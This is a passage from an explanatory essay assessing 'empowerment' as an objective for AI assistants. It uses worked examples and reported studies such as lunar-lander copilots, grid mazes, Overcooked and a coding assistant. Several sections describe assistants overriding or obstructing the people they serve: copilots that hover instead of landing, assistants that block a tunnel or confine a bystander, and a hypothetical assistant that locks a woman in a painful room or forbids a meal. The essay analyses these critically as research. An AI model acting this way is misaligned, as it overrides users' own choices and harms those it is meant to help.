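Stephen Zhao, in comments on Cannell's essay, gave two further examples. Tourists take submarine trips deep into the ocean, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to trees. His general point was that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences, even though this costs them empowerment. (He thought that the wish to die was the clearest example, although it raises questions that a submarine trip does not.)

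The tourist accepts the loss of control because she wants to see the deep ocean, and she would not mind if she could also step outside. The protester, however, wants the loss of control itself, because a person who can leave whenever she likes is easier to ignore. Other binding commitments, such as lifelong religious vows, are also meant to close off alternatives, so an assistant that kept those alternatives open would defeat the person's purpose.

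Many commitments limit a person's options now but make up for it with more options later. A mortgage ties up her income but gets her a house, so an assistant that looked far enough ahead would accept it. The difficult cases are commitments that never make up for the lost options, or that she values whether or not they do.

Zhao suggested that an assistant might have two modes, one for preserving empowerment and one for helping with an inferred goal, and switch between them when it detects that someone intends to commit. He expected this to create many new problems. One is that the assistant would again have to guess what the person wants.

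Heitzig and Potham handle irreversible decisions differently. In one of their models, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and can't reverse the choice. Carrying out the order ends the person's power to change their mind, so the robot has some reason to wait. But it also has a reason to obey eventually, because under their measure a person who can never get an order carried out has no power to attain the goal. The robot therefore asks for confirmation a limited number of times. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the measure discounts each step of delay by 1%, the robot asks once. By their formula, the discounted chance that the person gets what they meant is about 0.89 with no confirmation and 0.96 with one, and a second would lower it slightly.

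They add that a robot maximising a discounted form of channel capacity would obey such an order right away. This doesn't contradict the locked door example, because the robot in their model chooses only how many confirmations to require and can't refuse outright. The game also ends once the robot obeys, so it has no low-scoring state to avoid, whereas the woman's assistant locks the door because of the nine steps that come afterwards.

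### Assistants that got in the way

Nobody has observed an assistant keeping someone in pain or boredom for the sake of that person's empowerment. The examples of the painful room, the records office and the refused anaesthetic follow from the formula and the stated assumptions, and no one has tested them on people. But researchers have observed assistants, mostly in simulations, preventing others from reaching the state they were aiming for.

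The closest case to the locked door comes from Franzmeyer and colleagues. They placed two simulated agents on a grid, a leader with a goal and an assistant that did not know the goal. The assistant tried to maximise the leader's choice. The team's estimates of choice included the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps and the entropy of the leader's later state. In a world without chance, that entropy equals the leader's effective empowerment.

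In one set-up, the leader's reward lay at the dead end of a tunnel, which had the lowest choice scores on the grid because a tunnel offers few places to go. Cannell reports that an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the leader from entering the tunnel, while one with a longer horizon moved aside. The assistant with the short horizon met all the conditions of the locked door: it added up the leader's future choice, it could block the route, and it got no reward for the leader's success. The leader was a simulated agent with no feelings, so the only harm was that it missed its reward.

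Du and colleagues saw a related failure in their study of the simulated lunar lander, where a copilot could change the player's commands. They trained the copilot on the reward

R = R_original + c × E

R_original rewards a landing at the right site and penalises a crash. E is the player's empowerment, estimated from the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random continuations, and c is a weight that the researchers choose. The copilot received the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the landing site.

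A weight of 0.001 gave the best results of those tested, which ranged from 0.00001 to 10. Larger weights put more emphasis on keeping the craft steady. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

The craft probably hovers because it can still reach many places from the air, while on the ground it stays where it is. The player wants to land, but landing leads to a state with a low score, just as the door does for the woman. The hovering may also be partly due to the copilot looking only a short way ahead. Du and colleagues observed this failure, and they acknowledge that too much emphasis on empowerment can stop the player landing at all. They describe the hovering in words but don't measure it, so we can't say how quickly landings fell as the weight on empowerment rose.

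With the weight at 0.001, the copilot was a real help. Du and colleagues first tested it with simulated pilots, each of which had a different fault:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the empowerment term | Copilot with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
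| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied from person to person, and nobody told them how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment term and 17% without it.

This is good evidence for empowerment as a small addition to an objective that already rewards landing, but we can infer little from it about an assistant that maximises empowerment alone. The landing reward steered the assistant towards a good outcome, and in the painful room a reward for comfort would have to do the same. When the empowerment term grew large enough to outweigh the landing reward, the assistant obstructed the pilot instead of helping.

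A smaller failure occurred in their grid experiment with the person trapped by blocks. When the assistant used the measure of spread instead of empowerment, and the person started in a corner, the success rate fell from 100% to 99% over 100 trials. Du and colleagues explain that the inaccurate measure could occasionally lead the assistant to block the goal. On a large grid, blocking one square barely lowers either measure, and neither reflects whether the person wants to reach that square.

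### When the assistant helps someone else

So far, the person who loses out has been the one the assistant is trying to empower. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025, since revised) studies what happens to other people nearby. Its grid worlds contained an assistant, a user it helped, and a bystander. Simple path-planning programs played the user and the bystander, and each earned a reward for reaching a goal. One reaching it did not stop the other from doing so.

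In one layout, boxes trapped the user in a corner and the bystander had to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learnt to push a box into the hallway, which freed the user but shut the bystander in. It gained nothing by blocking the hallway, because the user would have been just as free if the assistant had stepped aside without moving the box. In another layout, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so more often as training went on.

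The team then made 110 versions of the first layout by moving the goal and a key that unlocked the reward. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway. We can't infer from these results how common the problem would be elsewhere, because every version contained the same narrow hallway, and Yang and colleagues say the effect needs a bottleneck of this kind.

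The bystander loses out because the assistant's score leaves out the bystander's empowerment, whereas the woman in the painful room suffers because the score counts only her empowerment. An obvious remedy for the bystander is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of them and saw no significant change in the rest. Bystanders earned more reward than before, but users earned significantly less.

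The users' gain in empowerment shrank too, so their loss seems to come mainly from dividing the assistant's help between two people, rather than from having high control in a bad place. In a layout that the paper examines in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is fair, and note that an assistant that protects bystanders, even if its user ends up somewhat worse off, may be closer to what society wants.

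Counting everyone's empowerment could therefore stop an assistant from confining one person to free another. But it would not get the woman out of the painful room, because the assistant locked her in to raise her own empowerment score.

### What the studies asked people

Two of these experiments, the lunar-lander study and the coding-assistant study in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, had human participants. Both asked people what they thought of the help, but neither measured their wellbeing.

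In the lander study, participants rated statements from 1 to 7. They agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the empowerment term (6.4 against 5.55), and this difference remained significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. They also agreed more strongly that they had enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after the correction. When asked whether they preferred the empowerment copilot and had landed more successfully with it, they gave an average rating of 4.9, and the most common rating was 7. Some commented that it steadied the craft but gave them less control over the sideways thrusters, even though it was meant to increase their control.

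The researchers who tested the coding assistant came closer to asking people how they felt. They trained the assistant on another language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. From a random point in each solution, they took the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, was above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest exactly that much. In the study with people, the threshold was 1 in 16 for the continuation as a whole.

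Eighteen people worked on a programming problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
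| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

The differences in acceptance, deletion and enjoyment were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. In tests with a simulated programmer, one of the models trained this way helped to produce a correct program more than twice as often as the strongest alternative did.

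People evidently liked this assistant better, but empowerment may not be the reason, because the assistant also interrupted them less often and made shorter suggestions. The training used the predictability of the next piece of text as a rough substitute for a programmer's control over later states, which it never calculated. The reasoning was that a person who types easily predicted text is exerting little influence.

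This assistant also had no way to stop the programmer from leaving. It could suggest text, but the programmer could reject every suggestion or stop work, so the study could not have shown the kind of harm that the painful room illustrates. The enjoyment question compared two ways of doing the same task and did not measure whether the task itself was pleasant or tedious. To test the dreary case, researchers would have to offer people a dull activity with many options and a pleasant one with few, let an assistant influence which one they do, and ask them afterwards how they felt.

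## How does the planning horizon change what counts as empowering?

The horizon n sets how many actions ahead empowerment is calculated. An assistant that lets a person sleep because exhaustion would reduce their control tomorrow must look at least that far ahead. If it looked only a minute ahead, it would have a reason to keep them awake. In its original version, empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's next n actions to a single reading taken after the last one, so nothing that happens after that reading can affect the score. Earlier events affect the score only if they change what the person can bring about by the time of the reading.

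### What comes within reach

Suppose a woman can reach eight places in her flat within four steps, and the front door is a fifth step away. At a horizon of four steps, her empowerment is 3 bits whether the door opens onto a city or a brick wall. At a horizon of twenty, it would be far more than 3 bits only if the door opened onto the city.

Klyubin and colleagues made the general observation in 2008. In a uniform grid world, empowerment grows only logarithmically with the horizon. It jumps when the growing horizon takes in something out of the ordinary, such as an object that the agent can move. For an agent that can step in four directions or stay put, the number of squares within reach is 2n² + 2n + 1:

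| Horizon | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 bits |
| 20 | 841 | 9.72 bits |
| 40 | 3,281 | 11.68 bits |

Once the horizon is more than a few steps long, doubling it adds about 2 bits of empowerment, because it roughly quadruples the number of squares the agent can reach. In an earlier simulation, an agent beside a box it could push had up to 7.79 bits at a horizon of 5, as much as it would have had without the box at a horizon of 10. An agent eight squares away would have gained nothing from the box at a horizon of 5, because it could not have reached the box in five steps.

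The length of a step matters too, since ten one-second steps and ten one-day steps are very different horizons. Salge and colleagues note that the number of steps and their length are closely related. They also found that changing an agent's power can reverse the ranking of two states. One pendulum position scored higher than another with a weak motor but lower with a stronger one. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), changing the number of actions, the number of readings and the gap between them reproduces several existing measures of control in dynamical systems. "Empowerment" therefore covers a family of scores, which can rank the same two states differently.

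### Four steps under treatment

Medical treatment often takes away control now and gives back more later. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient unable to affect anything for 4 steps, after which she has 2 bits of choice at every step. Without it, she has 1 bit at every step. Assume that every sequence of effective choices ends in a different state, so that the bits add up. With the treatment, her empowerment over a horizon of n steps is then 2(n − 4) bits, or zero if n is less than 4. Without it, her empowerment is n bits.

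| Horizon | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| 8 steps | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 12 steps | 16 bits | 12 bits |

Given the same patient and treatment, an assistant with a horizon of 5 would oppose it, one with a horizon of 8 would be indifferent, and one with a horizon of 12 would support it.

If the treatment takes away control for k steps and raises it from a bits a step to b bits, the two scores are equal at

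n = bk / (b − a)

With k = 4, a = 1 and b = 2, this gives 8 steps. If the treatment raised her control only to 1.25 bits a step, the assistant would need a horizon of more than 20 steps to support it. If the treatment ended her pain but left her control at 1 bit a step, the assistant would not support it at any horizon.

The four steps under treatment could be painless sleep or agony. Either way, at a horizon of 12, the treated patient can bring about any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 final states. If the agony leaves a memory, that memory is the same in all 65,536 states, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The scores in the table are therefore the same for both versions of the treatment, and an assistant choosing between them would have no preference.

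A longer horizon corrects the first mistake, refusing a useful treatment, but makes it easier to overlook what the agent goes through along the way. In the uniform grid world, an agent with a horizon of 100 can reach 20,201 squares. If it can't move for the first 4 steps, it can still reach 18,625, a loss of only about 0.12 bit of empowerment. Anything that later let the agent reach 9% more squares would make up for those four steps, however bad they were.

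In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani propose empowerment for robots that work with humans, but they call the time horizon a "critical limitation" and the "central free parameter" of the calculation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need a vastly longer one to account for things that people dislike now and benefit from later. They compare this with environmental law, which restricts what people may do today to limit long-term damage. They conclude that the principle best suits short encounters in which a robot has to avoid getting in someone's way. The formula allows a longer horizon, but they think that using one in practice would require new methods.

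Long horizons are difficult largely because of the computation they require. The most direct method lists every possible sequence of actions, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the length of the list by the number of available actions. With five actions, there are about 10 million sequences at a horizon of 10 and 95 trillion at a horizon of 20. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this growth confines empowerment to short stretches of space and time. It proposes replacing single actions with "options", longer courses of action that each count as one unit, so that a few can cover a long period. Without a method like this, a designer may end up choosing a horizon because it is short enough to compute, and it could easily be too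 short to include a patient's recovery.

### Counting the whole path

Another response to the treatment example is to record what happens along the way as well as at the end. The original version of empowerment measures only the end state, which leaves out a good deal. A pianist might play any of a thousand pieces and then close the lid. If the measurement is taken after the music stops and doesn't include anyone's memory of it, every piece leads to the same final state, so being able to choose among them adds nothing to her empowerment.

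Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that includes every state up to the horizon. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, so the thousand pieces would count separately. The score can't be lower than the original, because the final state is part of the path, and it can be far higher. In the uniform grid world, each action leads to a different next square, so there are 5ⁿ paths over n steps. This gives 11.6 bits instead of 5.93 at a horizon of 5, and about 93 bits instead of 11.68 at a horizon of 40.

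The whole-path version includes the four steps of treatment, but pain during them doesn't lower the score. Pain that the patient can't affect is the same on every path, so it leaves the score unchanged. The score rises if she has some control over the pain. Suppose she is awake and can make it a little sharper or duller at each of the four steps by shifting her weight. She then has 2⁴ = 16 ways of getting through the treatment, which add 4 bits. At a horizon of 5, the painful treatment scores 6 bits, treatment under sedation scores 2 and no treatment scores 5. The painful and sedated treatments would at least score the same under the original version.

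Counting paths also lets trivial influence accumulate. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a robot can give a person three steps of control over either a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person might want, or a set of four goals the person could reach. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals, they can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which gives 13 paths, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised this score would offer the board.

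It would do the same if it counted only final states, because the board allows 64 of them (6 bits) and the goals allow 5 (about 2.3 bits). The two versions give increasingly different scores as the horizon lengthens. The endpoint score can't rise above 7 bits because the board has only 128 patterns, while the whole-path score rises by 3 bits at every step.

In its original form, empowerment also assumes that the person fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance. This becomes less realistic at longer horizons, because there is more time for something to go wrong. A patient with a complication would call the doctor. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, therefore let the agent react to what it senses on the way. The score becomes

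max I(final reading; actions and intermediate readings)

where the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing each action in the light of what has happened so far.

One test used a simulated bridge, three steps long, with water on both sides and open ground at the far end. A random wind could blow the agent into the water, where it died. When the calculation used sequences of actions fixed in advance, the empowerment score dipped towards the middle of the bridge because many of the sequences ended in the water. An agent that moved towards higher scores therefore stayed on the near side. When the calculation let the agent react along the way, the score rose all the way across, so the agent crossed to the open ground. Without wind, the two calculations give the same score, because the agent can predict every outcome and gains nothing by reacting.

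Process empowerment is therefore better at detecting control that comes after a risky period, and many treatments involve such a period. But it still scores only how the process ends. The intermediate readings help to steer towards the final reading and to predict it, but a painful process and a pleasant one can have the same score if they lead to the same final states with the same probabilities.

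As Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, the intermediate readings also bring the effects of chance into the score along with those of the agent's actions. Suppose that at the first step a woman's pain settles at random on one of four equally likely levels and stays there until the end. Nothing she does affects it, so it adds nothing under the original formula. Under process empowerment it adds 2 bits, because an early reading predicts the final one exactly. Tiomkin and colleagues describe a version that would count only the agent's influence, but they have no comparable algorithm for calculating it.

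Researchers have not settled on one of these versions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work defines the "future state" in different ways, and adopts a definition in which the agent reacts as it goes and influences states many steps ahead.

### An assistant that moved aside

The best experimental evidence that a longer horizon can help comes from a maze study by Franzmeyer and colleagues, first published in 2021. A short-sighted assistant blocked the dead-end tunnel that held the leader's reward, while a more far-sighted one stayed clear of it. The team tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7.

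Suppose that a maze has 40 squares, 4 of them in a dead-end tunnel, and that no two squares are more than 12 steps apart. At a horizon of 3, a leader at the end of the tunnel can reach only the 4 tunnel squares (2 bits of empowerment), while a leader in the open can reach up to 25 squares (about 4.6 bits), so the assistant has a reason to keep the leader out of the tunnel. At a horizon of 12, the leader can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is as high at the end of the tunnel as anywhere else. Blocking the entrance would now only lower the leader's empowerment by cutting it off from the tunnel, so the assistant does best to stand somewhere else.

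The longer horizon worked because the leader could walk out of the tunnel again, so the low score inside was temporary. It gave the assistant no information about the reward. A longer horizon would not help the woman in the painful room, whose assistant locked the door to stop her leaving for a comfortable place with fewer options. She could not return from the comfortable place, and each further step there would add only 1 bit, compared with nearly 4 bits per step in the room if the effects of her choices accumulate.

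Even in the maze, looking further ahead did not always help. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the method of Du and colleagues, which estimates empowerment from the spread of final states after random actions. An assistant using this method blocked the tunnel at horizons of 3 and 12 but not at 1. Someone who moves at random tends to wander back and forth, so 12 random steps may seldom lead out of a tunnel that 12 deliberate steps would leave easily. This could explain the failure at 12, but not why the assistant kept out of the way at 1. The horizon a designer sets is only an upper limit on how far ahead the calculation reaches, and the estimation method may fall well short of it.

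### Ten coins and a good meal

A long horizon leads an assistant to protect a person's options so well that she never gets to use them. This differs from the error in the treatment example, where a short horizon can lead the assistant to refuse something that will do a person good.

Suppose a woman has ten coins and can spend each one in a different shop, on either of two things. She can end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so her empowerment is 10 bits. She would like to spend one coin on a good meal tonight, which would leave her with nine coins and 9 bits. The meal wouldn't add to her later options, because it will be over long before the planning horizon ends and she could manage on the bread she has at home. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would therefore keep her from buying the meal, however good it was.

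Each day the horizon moves forward by a day, and the assistant compares ten coins with nine again and reaches the same answer. The calculation does include spending, since all 10 bits come from things she could buy. But the sequences of actions in the calculation serve only to score a state, and as Tiomkin and colleagues stress, the agent never carries them out. If the horizon instead ended on a fixed date, such as the last day of a holiday, an assistant that cared only about that day would have no reason to keep guarding the coins once the day came.

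Whether death sets such a date depends on what the calculation measures. If the final reading comes from the woman's own senses and falls after her death, her empowerment is zero with either ten coins or nine. The assistant then stops objecting to the meal, though it has no reason to encourage it either. If the calculation uses the state of the world instead, the assistant may still object, because she can decide which of two relatives will inherit each coin. Ten coins therefore give her 10 bits of empowerment even on her last evening.

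The assistant objects only to the part of the price that buys pleasure. It would not object to a meal she needed, because hunger would weaken her and leave her with fewer options later, or to a meal where she met a useful acquaintance.

### Where should the cutoff go?

Jacob Cannell and Stephen Zhao argued about both kinds of error in the comments on Cannell's 2022 essay. Zhao cited the simulated lunar lander, in which a copilot that put too much weight on empowerment hovered instead of letting the player land. He took this as evidence that maximising empowerment is not safe.

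Cannell replied that the game was far too short to show which actions give the most empowerment in the long run. He said hovering makes sense only when empowerment is measured over a short time. He asked Zhao to imagine a lander with limited fuel, a pilot who dies if it crashes, and a mission that goes on for years after a safe landing. Over that length of time, landing gives the most empowerment.

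He is right about the case he describes. But the assistant would support that landing because of the years of activity that follow it, without considering why the pilot wants to land. If she were landing for the last time, to retire to a quiet place where she could do less than in the air, the assistant would still ignore her reasons, and a longer horizon would make the landing look worse because it would count more of those quiet years.

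Cannell accepted that people sometimes have to choose between an immediate pleasure and their later options, and that an assistant maximising empowerment would always choose the options. He saw empowerment as a stand-in only for what people value in the long term, beyond some reasonable cutoff in time. Short-term values would have to be modelled separately, for example by learning them from data, and he expected them to be much easier to model.

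Zhao doubted that anyone could say what a reasonable cutoff would be. An assistant with too near a cutoff is short-sighted, and one with too distant a cutoff always has people save their money and never lets them spend it. A fixed number of days would create odd cases on either side, and he did not think that a cutoff that varied with the situation would be easy to build. The treatment example supports his doubt. At a horizon of 8 the two scores are equal, so a treatment that took one step longer would lose, 6 bits to 8, and one that took one step less would win, 10 bits to 8.

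Cannell had two answers about saving. The first was that people die, which limits how far ahead their own empowerment extends, although he expected advanced AI to remove that limit eventually. The second was that most spending exchanges one kind of empowerment for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and money spent on a submarine trip buys knowledge and a story to tell. He conceded that some purchases don't do this, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

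The second answer reduces the problem, because people get a great deal from friends, and an assistant that counted friendships as options would not make them miserly in every respect. But it would approve of the evening with friends for what they could do for her later. It would therefore score a dull dinner with influential people above a happy one with an old friend who is about to move abroad for good.

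If the horizon could vary with the situation, someone who thinks the treatment is worth having could pick 12, and someone who thinks it isn't could pick 5. To know which horizon is right for this patient, a designer would already have to know whether she would be better off with the treatment. If the designer can judge that, the assistant could use the judgement directly.

### Discounts and sums

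Instead of picking one cutoff, a designer can count every future step and give the later ones less weight. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of this kind, a discounted sum in which the information at step t counts γᵗ times as much as the information now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Applied to the treatment example, with a 2-bit or 1-bit choice at each step, the sums are

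treatment: 2γ⁴ / (1 − γ)

no treatment: 1 / (1 − γ)

The treatment doubles the patient's control, so it has the higher score if the weight on each step falls by less than half during the four steps she loses. That is true when γ is above about 0.84, where γ⁴ is more than one half. With γ = 0.8, the totals are 4.1 bits with the treatment and 5 without it. With γ = 0.9, they are 13.1 and 10. Discounting removes the sudden cutoff, but which option scores higher now depends on γ, as it used to depend on n. Someone still has to choose γ, and the same value means different things when a step is an hour and when it is a week.

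Adding up the scores for several horizons has a similar effect. If the designer adds the scores for every horizon from 1 to N, the treatment scores lower when N is 13 (90 bits to 91) and higher when N is 14 (110 to 105), so the verdict changes at 14 steps instead of 8. Under a stricter rule, the assistant would support only options that score higher at every horizon, and so would reject any treatment that begins with a loss of control.

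With discounting, decisions about treatments depend on the choice of γ, and a designer who chose it well might get sensible decisions in most ordinary cases. But discounting still doesn't account for how the patient feels during the treatment, because the four steps add zero to each sum whether the patient is in agony or asleep.

Discounting does not change the result in the coin example. Cannell suggested that an assistant's discount rate could match people's own, so that it would give up some of their long-term options for short-term ones. But a woman who keeps her coin has 10 bits of empowerment tonight and every day after, while a woman who eats the meal has 9. Keeping the coin therefore scores higher under any positive weights, even if the assistant gives almost no weight to anything after tonight. If the shops were shut until next week and the horizon ended before then, both choices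 would score zero, and the assistant would still have no reason to prefer the meal.

That leaves Cannell's proposal to learn people's short-term values separately and add them to the score. A designer would then have to decide how many bits a good meal is worth. If it were worth half a bit, the assistant would still stop her from buying it. If it were worth a bit and a half, the assistant would let her buy one tonight, then make the same comparison and approve another on each of the next nine nights, until she had no coins left.

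## If almost every goal needs control, is control a good enough stand-in for welfare?

Founding a school and sailing round the world both take money, health, allies and time. Many of the options that an assistant would guard for a person are useful for either goal. Agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro described an early version of it in 2008. Most writers treat it as a warning, because an AI system might seek power over people whatever its final goal.

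*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay, argues that if nearly every long-term goal requires control, an assistant can help a person by giving her as many long-run options as possible, without finding out which goal she has. This is the best defence of empowerment because it doesn't require the measure to reflect how good states are. The person knows what is good for her, even though the assistant doesn't, and she will use her options to get it.

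Cannell put the claim as a formula in the comments under the essay. Let V(w) be how much a person values a state of the world w, let P(w) be her power in that state, and let γ be the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the plan that maximises

Σ γᵗ P(wₜ)

becomes approximately the same as the plan that maximises

Σ γᵗ V(wₜ)

for a wide class of value functions V. Cannell thinks that human patience falls at least partly within the range where this works. He relies on existing convergence theorems and does not prove the formula himself, and he accepts that it fails for some values, such as those of a person who wants to die.

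Cannell also argues from uncertainty. People's values are complicated and change over time, so any model of them contains errors, and the errors grow the further ahead it predicts. An assistant that accounted for this would treat a very wide range of future values as possible, and Cannell holds that helping with all of them at once amounts to maximising the person's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues to support a similar idea, that most reward functions favour having more future choices. But people's values are not a random sample of all possible reward functions, and much of the dispute depends on that difference.

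The "almost" in Cannell's title refers to his concession that an assistant would have to learn people's short-term values separately. If those learned values counted each day's pain as it came, they could also cover pain that lasts for years. But then the learned values, not empowerment, would give the assistant a reason to relieve the pain.

### A floor under average reward

Cannell himself recognises that the original form of empowerment is a poor basis for his argument. Some sequence of keystrokes, typed now, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity covers every possible sequence, so it counts that money as within your reach, although you have no way of finding the right one. Heitzig and Potham similarly object that the measure ignores the limits on people's ability to reason and choose.

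*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, avoids this by using effective empowerment, which depends on how the person really behaves. In full, it is the average of

ℰ = Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is the state at a random later step. That later step is on average about 10 steps away when γ is 0.9 and about 100 when γ is 0.99.

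The theorem concerns a person with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. She is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected reward). She acts at random when β is 0 and nearly always takes the best action when β is large. If two actions have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 5 and 88% of the time when β is 10.

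Let J be the long-run reward she achieves, averaged over all the reward functions she might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Myers and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, for any β above zero and any γ close enough to 1,

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is about 2.718. Rearranged, the average reward J is at least (e/β)√ℰ. Effective empowerment therefore puts a floor under average reward. To their knowledge, this was the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

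One assumption, skill coverage, is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The other, ergodicity, is that the person and the robot can act in some way that gives every state some chance of occurring.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a person's actions can't carry more information about the distant future than about her reward function. When γ is close to 1, the later moment is so far off that a single action no longer directly affects the state at that moment. The action still gives information about that state, but only because it reveals what she wants, which determines where she will spend her time. The second step limits how much her actions can reveal about her reward function. A Boltzmann-rational person acts almost at random when little is at stake, so her actions reveal much about what she wants only if pursuing it brings her a good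 deal of reward.

This result explains why the assistant need not know the reward function. But it is weaker than it may look, because raising the lower bound on the average reward need not raise the average reward itself. Suppose that β is 10 and that an assistant doubles ℰ from 0.5 to 1 (in natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits). The lower bound rises from 0.19 to 0.27, but the average reward could still fall from 0.8 to 0.4 without contradicting the theorem.

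The floor is also lower for people who choose more reliably. At the same ℰ, doubling β halves the floor. These people's actions reveal their preferences even when they have little to gain, so informative actions are weaker evidence that they are doing well.

The proof also assumes that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now, which is false when some moves can't be undone. The woman in the painful room could leave for a comfortable place but never return, so where she ended up depended on a single choice.

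Boltzmann-rationality also assumes that the person knows what her actions will do, since she chooses them by their actual consequences. A reader of Cannell's essay imagined an assistant that sits a person in front of a box, encrypts whatever she types, and lets the encrypted text decide the fate of the universe. She would have enormous control but couldn't use it to get anything she wanted. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because she can't choose keys for their results if she can't predict what they do.

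Myers and colleagues tested an assistant that maximises effective empowerment in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the person. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
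| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The column for the spread of final states gives results for the method of Du and colleagues, which did no better than an assistant that moved at random. Effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens, so it can be a good guide to helping someone in a shared task. But reward in this game comes only from serving food, and no part of the kitchen is unpleasant to stand in, so the game can't test what the assistant would do if the place with the most to control were also painful to be in.

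In practice, a designer also has to estimate ℰ. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* estimates it for a single step of writing code. The information that a programmer's next piece of text gives about later states can't exceed the uncertainty about that text. A language model can estimate this uncertainty, which gives an upper limit on effective empowerment. A high limit doesn't guarantee anything about reward, because the true effective empowerment may be far below it.

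### Four rooms

The skill coverage assumption matters most for the question of welfare. Under it, a fixed total of reward is divided among the states, and every division is equally likely, apart from a constant that brings the mean to zero, so no state is presumed better than any other. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which adapts the theorem to AI agents, also describes the assumption as making reward uniform over the states. It presents the result as a link between empowerment and power and makes no claim about welfare.

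Suppose there are only four states, each a room where a woman can spend the day. The first is comfortable, but in the second her back aches, in the third her head throbs, and in the fourth her skin burns. Her assistant has time to set up only one of two arrangements. It can open the three painful rooms and let her choose among them each morning, or it can open only the comfortable one. On one day in a hundred, she instead ends up in one of the four rooms at random, so that every state comes up, as ergodicity requires.

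Divide one unit of reward among the four rooms in a random way and leave out the constant, which affects both arrangements equally. Each room gets a quarter on average. If she always picks the best of the three painful rooms, her reward on an ordinary day is, on average,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 4 = 11/24 ≈ 0.46

The comfortable room alone gives an average reward of 0.25. The three painful rooms also give her more empowerment, about 1.5 bits compared with zero for the comfortable room. By both empowerment and average reward, the assistant should open the painful rooms.

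| How the reward is divided | Painful rooms open | Comfortable room open |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all divisions | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Equally among the four rooms | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All on the room where her skin burns | 0.99 | less than 0.01 |
| All on the comfortable room | less than 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row describes a person who wants only to be free of pain. The assumption allows this division, and its bad result is included in the average. But the average gives equal weight to people who would love to have burning skin. In three quarters of all divisions, the person's favourite room is a painful one, because three of the four rooms are painful.

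Counting more kinds of pain makes the average more misleading. If there were 30 distinguishable kinds of painful room and one comfortable room, the painful rooms would score about four times as high on average as the comfortable one, up from just under twice as high. Comfort would be the best state in only one division out of 31.

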